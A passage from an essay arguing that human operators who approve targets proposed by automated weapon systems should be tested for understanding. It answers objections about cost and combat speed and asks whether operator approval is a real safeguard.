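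Kwik quotes two authors who argue that a commander's full power to decide on a weapon's use can make up for being unable to understand its effects. This holds only when he rejects the weapon, which he can do safely without understanding it. Without that understanding, he has no grounds for accepting it.

### Cost and speed

Officers will object that all this is slow and labor-intensive. A test of 300 proposals at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. For a team of 30, that is 1,500 hours, or nearly 190 eight-hour shifts, every time the certificate expires. A force that is losing a war cannot spare those shifts, and it also has to replace casualties quickly with people who have little training.

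Testing operators would take time, but so does keeping people qualified for other dangerous work. Reactor operators must spend more than 50 hours at the controls each quarter to keep their licences active, although they also do useful work in those hours. A force short of people could test a random sample of operators from each unit, and confine new operators to targets where mistakes are unlikely or reversible.

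A stronger objection is that understanding takes too long in combat. The tests delay nothing because they take place before the fighting, but an operator who needs ten minutes to pass will also need ten minutes in combat. A rocket launcher can fire and drive away in that time, and if the enemy approves its own strikes in twenty seconds, the slower side may lose soldiers. For defences against incoming fire, the person to test is the officer who switches the system on. For a launcher about to fire, a commander might reasonably accept a shorter review and a higher risk of error, as long as he knows from the tests how much higher the risk is.

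The objection is weak when the targets are buildings that planners chose long before the attack, because those targets don't require a decision in twenty seconds.

Tests might also show that some operators make matters worse by rejecting many correct targets and catching hardly any wrong ones. A force could then retrain them, give them better information, or remove them from the process and rely on limits on the weapon's use, but it could no longer tell the public that these operators' approval was the safeguard.
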